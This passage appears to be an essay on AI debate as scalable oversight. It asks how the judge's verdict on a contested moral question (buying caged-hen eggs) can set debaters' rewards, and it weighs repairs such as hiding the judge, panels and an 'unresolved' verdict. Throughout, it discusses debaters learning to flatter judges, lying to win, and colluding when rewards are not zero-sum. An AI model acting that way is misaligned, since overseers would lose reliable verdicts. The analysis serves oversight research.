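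Some of the questions concerned a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In one case, someone can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In harsher cases, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. People who read about the switch first rated flipping it 3.2 on average, or mildly good, while people who had just read a harsher case rated it 4.2, or mildly bad. The order affected philosophers no less than other participants.

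The effect of wording was even larger. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Another version described the same programs by how many people would die. On the first problem of this kind they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the risky program when the wording was about saving people, and 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

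Each philosopher saw a randomly chosen wording, so the difference suggests that at least 47% of them would have chosen differently with the other wording. If one program is the right choice, each of these people would be wrong under one of the two wordings. Averaged over both wordings, the error rate among all the philosophers is therefore at least 23.5%, whichever program is right. This figure doesn't apply to moral questions in general, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman picked a type of problem already known for its framing effects.

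The calculation partly answers Dai's objection, since it puts a minimum on the error rate for some questions without an answer key. But Irving's proposal needs a maximum, and tests of order and wording can't provide one because a judge may give the same wrong answer every time.

Careful thought didn't make the philosophers more consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect and consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Familiarity with the cases, self-reported expertise and a stable prior opinion didn't help either. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases as equally bad or good when they read the switch case first, compared with 56% when they read it second. These results are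 a reason to be cautious about using experts to estimate ε. However, the participants typically spent less than two minutes on each case, so experts who discuss a question for weeks might do better.

Order seemed to affect people's acceptance of moral principles less than their judgments about cases. In the 2012 study, order had substantially influenced which principles philosophers accepted. But in the follow-up, 59% of those who read the switch case first accepted that it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them, compared with 62% of those who read it second. This difference could easily be due to chance.

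Some changes of mind may also be reasonable. Someone who reads about the hiker first might notice a feature of the switch case that they would otherwise have missed. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", which could justify choosing the safe program. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the wording should then have affected answers to the second problem just as strongly, and its effect there was weaker. But researchers still have to argue that a difference is irrelevant before they can call a reversal a mistake.

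The same method would work for the hen debate. Researchers could reverse the order of the speeches, and could also ask whether buying the eggs is acceptable instead of whether it is wrong.

Suppose two judges pass all of these tests. They give the usual answers to easy moral questions, known biases don't affect them after a debate, and their verdicts don't depend on order or wording. One concludes that buying the eggs is wrong and the other that it isn't. If the question has a single right answer, one of the judges is mistaken, but we can't tell which from their test results.

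### Factual questions without an answer key

A defender of debate could reply that many factual verdicts can't be checked against a known answer either. Nobody can now count the hens that died on a farm whose records burned a century ago, but we don't conclude that every verdict about that farm is worthless.

If the debate is about bird deaths on a farm with no records, researchers can test the judge on similar farms that have them. They can hide the records of a hundred such farms, run the debates and compare the verdicts with the number of dead birds, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments. If the judge does well, this is some evidence that the verdict on the farm with no records is right, because the same kinds of reasoning apply to it. For a contested moral question, the closest equivalent is to test the judge on moral questions with agreed answers. But people reached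 that agreement using the same kind of judgment that the test is supposed to check, and that judgment hasn't produced agreement on the contested questions.

The reply is stronger for factual questions far from anything researchers can check. UK AISI's researchers warn that judges who are accurate in a subject like mathematics may not be accurate where nobody can verify the answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research on AI safety, optimization skews their mistakes toward the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training debaters to win verdicts creates similar pressure on any subject, so a good record on checkable questions may overstate how reliable the judge is on the rest.

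Whether hens consciously feel pain is one of these harder factual questions, and the case against buying the eggs depends on the answer. Hens' behavior and nervous systems provide evidence, but nobody has a way to measure a hen's experience directly and test a judge's verdicts against it. A verdict on this question therefore calls for much of the same caution as a moral verdict.

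## Can the rule be repaired while the verdict still decides the reward?

Designers who can't prove that a judge's moral verdicts are right can still try to make them harder to exploit. Several changes would do this while leaving the decision with the judge, but they all have drawbacks.

### Assigning the sides

Assigning sides at random stops debaters from moving to the popular side. It also lets the debater for "wrong" learn from a hen debate it was likely to lose. If the reward is the judge's final probability, the training algorithm can compare several speeches for "wrong" before the same judge and reinforce the ones that moved the judge furthest. The judge's prior lowers the reward for all of these speeches but doesn't change their order.

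But the prior still affects the verdict, and debaters can still learn which premises and styles the judge likes. A debater that always gets its side from a coin flip also never learns which answer to give, so users can't simply take the system's first answer after training. They have to run the whole debate and rely on the judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied a compromise called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and its opponent must argue for the other. The questions had an answer key, and the protagonist was right on 71% to 88% of them, depending on the type of task. When the protagonist was wrong, the AI judges noticed far more often than in open consultancy, where there is no opponent. When it was right, they believed it somewhat less often than in open consultancy.

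These results provide little evidence about debaters that choose a side in order to win. Kenton and colleagues took existing debates with assigned sides and labeled as the protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The protagonist's side was therefore the model's own answer, not a guess about the judge. A protagonist trained on verdicts would have reason to guess which side the judge will favor. In the hen debate, its opponent would still have to defend "wrong", but the system's own answer would drift toward "not wrong".

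### Hiding the judge

The models that Carro and colleagues tested often switched sides after reading a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. Designers could try to repair the rule by withholding the description. They could also draw the judge at random from a large pool after the debaters have finished.

Suppose seven out of ten judges lean toward "not wrong" and three toward "wrong", and a debate between equally good debaters doesn't change which way any judge leans. A debater that knows its judge's leaning and can choose its side wins every time. If it knows only how the ten judges split, it wins 70% of the time by always defending "not wrong". Hiding the judge's identity therefore reduces the reward for flattery, but the popular answer still wins more than twice as often as the unpopular one.

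When a single AI model judges every debate, hiding it from the debaters won't help for long, because they can learn its preferences from their rewards. Even if they never did, the judge could still favor one side. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how hiding the judge affects the arguments, because models that weren't given a description of the judge were only asked to pick a side, not to debate.

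Hiding the judge's views from debaters would keep them from fitting their explanations to the listener. Michael and colleagues let judges respond between turns, partly so that debaters would understand what the judge believed. In the hen debate, a debater might learn from these responses that the judge condemns keeping a dog in a tiny crate, which is a good place to start an argument about cages. It might also learn that the judge resents being lectured about food. Designers could limit judges to questions about facts, but even asking whether hens feel pain reveals something about a judge's moral views.

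### Paying for a change of mind

At many Oxford-style public debates, the audience votes before and after the speeches, and the side that gains more votes wins. An AI debater's reward could likewise depend on how far the judge's probability moved toward its answer. In the hen debate, the judge's confidence in "not wrong" falls from 80% to 60%. "Not wrong" still wins on the final verdict, but "wrong" wins on the change because it gained 20 percentage points.

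In the log-odds model, this makes the winner depend only on the difference in persuasive strength, not on the prior. A debater that can choose its side no longer gains just by picking the popular one, though style still counts as much as before.

The repair does less when the sides are assigned and the reward is already the judge's final probability. Neither debater can affect the judge's starting probability, so subtracting it lowers the reward for every speech for "wrong" by the same 0.20. The differences in reward between better and worse speeches don't change, so the debater learns the same things.

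The new rule also rewards a debater for misleading a judge who was right. If buying the eggs is not wrong, the judge's confidence in the truth fell from 80% to 60%, and the debater that caused the drop wins. The possible gains are also unequal, because with this judge the debater for "not wrong" can gain at most 20 points, while its opponent can gain 80. Some judges may drift toward 50% whenever they hear two competent speakers disagree. With such judges, a debater could do well by always defending the unpopular answer, which is no better than always defending the popular one.

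A rational judge's confidence wouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the judge expected the debate to bring their confidence down to 70% on average, they should already be 70% confident. Their confidence can still change a lot in a particular debate, but they must expect the possible rises and falls to cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a rational judge who is 80% confident in "not wrong" will end at either 90% or 40%. The chances of these outcomes depend on which answer is right:

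| If the right answer is | Chance of ending at 90% | Chance of ending at 40% | Average final confidence in "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not wrong" | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| "Wrong" | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Unknown, as it is to the judge | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A debater that knows no more than this judge can't expect to gain from defending either side. A debater that knows the right answer can expect to gain 20 points by defending "wrong" when that is the right answer, and 5 points by defending "not wrong" when that is. So if the judge is rational, the rule rewards debaters for knowing more than the judge and siding with the truth. A debater can also gain from an irrational judge's predictable mistakes.

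The human experiments show when the rule might help. In the debates about scientific discoveries in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, rewarding each switch would have rewarded the debater defending the truth 83% of the time, compared with 58% for rewarding the final verdict. Among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 debates, however, the true side got about 65% of the switches and 71% of the final verdicts.

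Most judges of scientific discoveries began with the wrong answer, while most COVID-19 judges began with the right one. Rewarding debaters for changing the judge's mind removes the true side's advantage with judges who already believe it, so the rule looks better when judges start out mistaken. With a contested moral question, designers don't know whether the judges start out right or wrong.

The rule also depends on an accurate record of what the judge believed before the debate. At a public debate, supporters of one side can vote against it at first and then pretend to be persuaded. An AI judge may have no such motive, but its first answer could vary between attempts, so designers would need to ask it several times.

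### Judges who disagree with each other

A panel of judges with different moral views makes it harder to win by flattering one of them, though how much harder depends on how the panel combines their opinions. Suppose three judges start out 10%, 40% and 90% confident that buying the eggs is wrong, and an argument moves each of them by the same amount in log-odds.

| How the panel decides | What the debater for "wrong" needs or gains | Whom it pays to persuade |
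|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Needs an advantage of just over 0.41 | The 40% judge |
| Average probability | An advantage of 1.0 adds 13, 24 and 6 points to the three judges' confidence | Mostly the 40% judge, but the others count too |
| Unanimous vote | Needs an advantage of just over 2.20 | The 10% judge |

Real arguments don't persuade everyone equally. An appeal to the hens' suffering may persuade one judge, while an appeal to a farmer's duty persuades another. Under majority rule, a debater needs only two of the three judges and can ignore or even insult the third judge's values. Averaging the judges' confidence gives the debater some reason to persuade all three, but it still rewards an argument that raises one judge's confidence by 40 points and lowers the others' by 10 each.

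Requiring a unanimous verdict pushes debaters toward premises that every judge accepts. This is attractive for moral questions because it discourages arguments that appeal to only one group, but it also gives each judge a veto. If one judge thinks animals don't matter, the debater arguing "wrong" may be unable to win however good its case is. The debater arguing "not wrong" faces the same problem if a judge would never accept keeping animals in cages.

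Unanimity may also be rare. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), AI juries assessed 60 debates between different models and were unanimous in only 38.3% of their decisions. The researchers considered the juries too unreliable to use for their main findings. If a reward required unanimity, most such debates would produce no winner, and the debaters would learn little from them.

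Making the judges talk until they agree can also make their verdicts less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with a planted belief. Judges who were in the minority after the debate gave up their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus, compared with 25% when it didn't. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even when most judges on a panel had been given the true belief, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. A designer who wants unanimity should therefore collect the votes separately.

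Panels don't remove errors that most of their members share. In the same experiments, using seven AI judges instead of three brought no reliable improvement. Discussion did help panels that mixed models and personas, but the researchers didn't test voting in such panels, and the judges' differences weren't in moral outlook.

The choice of panel can also decide the result on a contested question. Replacing the 40% judge with a second 10% judge raises the advantage that "wrong" needs for a majority from 0.41 to 2.20. Designers could draw judges at random from the population, but then debaters would aim at the middle of public opinion. If designers instead give each moral tradition one seat, they have to decide what counts as a tradition.

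### A verdict of "unresolved"

When a panel splits, or a single judge ends at 60%, the most accurate report may be that the debate hasn't settled the question. If "unresolved" is an allowed verdict, debaters no longer have to pretend that the question is settled. They may also gamble less. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. A debater might gamble by searching for a subtle argument or by lying. It has less reason to lie if it can still earn some reward for showing that the question is open.

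A debater should have to argue successfully that ignorance is justified, as Irving and colleagues require. In their vacation example, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat that claim, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by any advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it.

In the hen debate, Alice could argue that nobody knows how to weigh a hen's suffering against a poor family's grocery bill. Bob could answer that the shopper can buy cage-free eggs at the same price. If that is true, the shopper doesn't have to weigh the two, and "unresolved" should lose. If Bob can say only that suffering feels more important to him, Alice has a good case.

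The danger is that "unresolved" always wins, because a debater can point to existing disagreement on any contested moral question. The judge should require more than that, such as a reason to think the disagreement would remain if everyone had the facts right and reasoned consistently. Irving and colleagues admit that although designers can see when debaters plead ignorance so often that debate has become useless, they may not be able to tell whether a particular plea was justified.

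The size of the reward matters too. Suppose a debater has a 60% chance of winning with "not wrong" and a 90% chance of convincing the judge that the question is unresolved. If both results earn a reward of 1, it will argue for "unresolved". If "unresolved" earns only 0.6, arguing for it has an expected reward of 0.54, compared with 0.6 for "not wrong", so the debater will defend "not wrong". On questions with an answer key, designers could adjust the reward until "unresolved" mostly marked questions on which verdicts were unreliable. The hen question has no answer key, so they would have to choose the reward without that check, and their choice would largely determine how often the system answered "unresolved".

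Whoever sets the rule also has to decide what the opponent gets. If "unresolved" gives each debater half the prize, the total stays the same and neither can gain unless the other loses. If it gives both more than half, they can do better by agreeing to keep the question unclear. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters have an incentive to collaborate whenever the rewards aren't zero-sum, which may reduce accuracy.

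### Voting for the better case

In competitive debating, by contrast, judges set aside their own opinions and vote for the side that argued better. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) explains that results would otherwise depend as much on who was judging as on how well the teams spoke. It asks judges to imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter" who has no existing view on the topic, follows the news, lacks specialist knowledge and isn't taken in by fallacies. The manual concedes that this voter is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world people."

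*Judge Training*, from the 2023 World Schools Debating Championships, likewise tells judges to set aside their opinion of the motion. If the hen judge could do this, its 80% prior would no longer matter. The debater for "wrong" would win because it argued better. A debater that exposed its opponent's invented statistic would also win, even if the judge still believed the opponent's conclusion.

Setting opinions aside is difficult, and some judges don't try. FIRE's *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?* describes American judges who announce their politics in advance, including one who promises to listen to conservative-leaning arguments but adds "be careful". AI judges may struggle too. Carro and colleagues' judge usually favored the same answer despite instructions to be objective.

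Asking judges to imagine a voter can also bring popular opinion back in. Under the Reagan Foundation's instructions for a 2027 debate series, judges take the perspective of the average American voter, who presumably has a view on whether buying eggs is wrong. Even WUDC's open-minded voter counts "widely shared moral intuitions" as reasons. A debater for "not wrong" could appeal to the intuition that ordinary grocery shopping isn't wrong, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give it.

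Some tournament norms don't suit short AI debates. The instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* treated dropped arguments as conceded, as tournaments do. Irving and colleagues instead want a debater to be able to win by exposing one flaw and ignoring everything else. If unanswered points counted as conceded, a debater could make ten weak claims about hens and win on the seven that its opponent had no space to answer.

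The deeper problem is that a vote for the better case isn't a verdict on the question. The hen judge could vote for "wrong" and still be 60% confident that buying the eggs is not wrong. In an ideal tournament, equally good teams would win equally often from either side, so the result would show which team debated better, not whether the motion was true.

Self-play changes this somewhat because both debaters have the same skill. If "wrong" keeps winning, there may be better arguments for it, which is some evidence that the verdict is correct. But the judge reached that verdict while ignoring relevant knowledge. WUDC tells judges to avoid using specialist knowledge, so a judge who happens to know that a claim about flock deaths is false may have to leave it standing if the opponent doesn't challenge it. A system that chose its answers under this rule would learn to give the answer it can argue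 for best. Both the judge's prior and the judge's knowledge would have less influence on that answer.

### Paying only for the facts

Designers could keep rewarding debaters by the verdict, but only on the factual parts of a moral dispute. In the hen debate, they would reward debaters for verdicts on whether cages cause more injuries and whether farms cage fewer hens when sales fall. The debaters could still discuss whether a hen's suffering matters, but they would get no reward for changing the judge's mind about it.

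This uses debate where it has the most experimental support. Designers can test judges on similar factual questions with known answers. If the judges do badly, designers can try to improve the debates, as Kenton and colleagues did by letting the solver reply when the judge was weak. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest choosing questions on which the debaters know more than the judge, such as those about the contents of thousands of pages of farm records.

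Facts and values can't always be separated cleanly. "Caged hens suffer more" sounds factual, but it may depend on how one compares a broken bone with years of boredom. The choice of facts can also favor a side. Debaters who chose their own would look for claims that are easy to win, so designers would have to write the list. Their list could be slanted too, for example if it had ten questions about injuries and one about food prices.

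Habits learned in factual debates may also carry over to moral ones. A debater that learned to sound certain about death rates may sound just as certain about the value of a hen's life, although nobody rewarded it for that.

The largest drawback is that the debate no longer answers the original question. Someone who asks whether buying the eggs is wrong would learn how the cages affect hens and how much difference one purchase is likely to make. The system could add that buying them is wrong if hens' suffering matters enough to outweigh the savings, but the person would have to decide whether it does matter that much.
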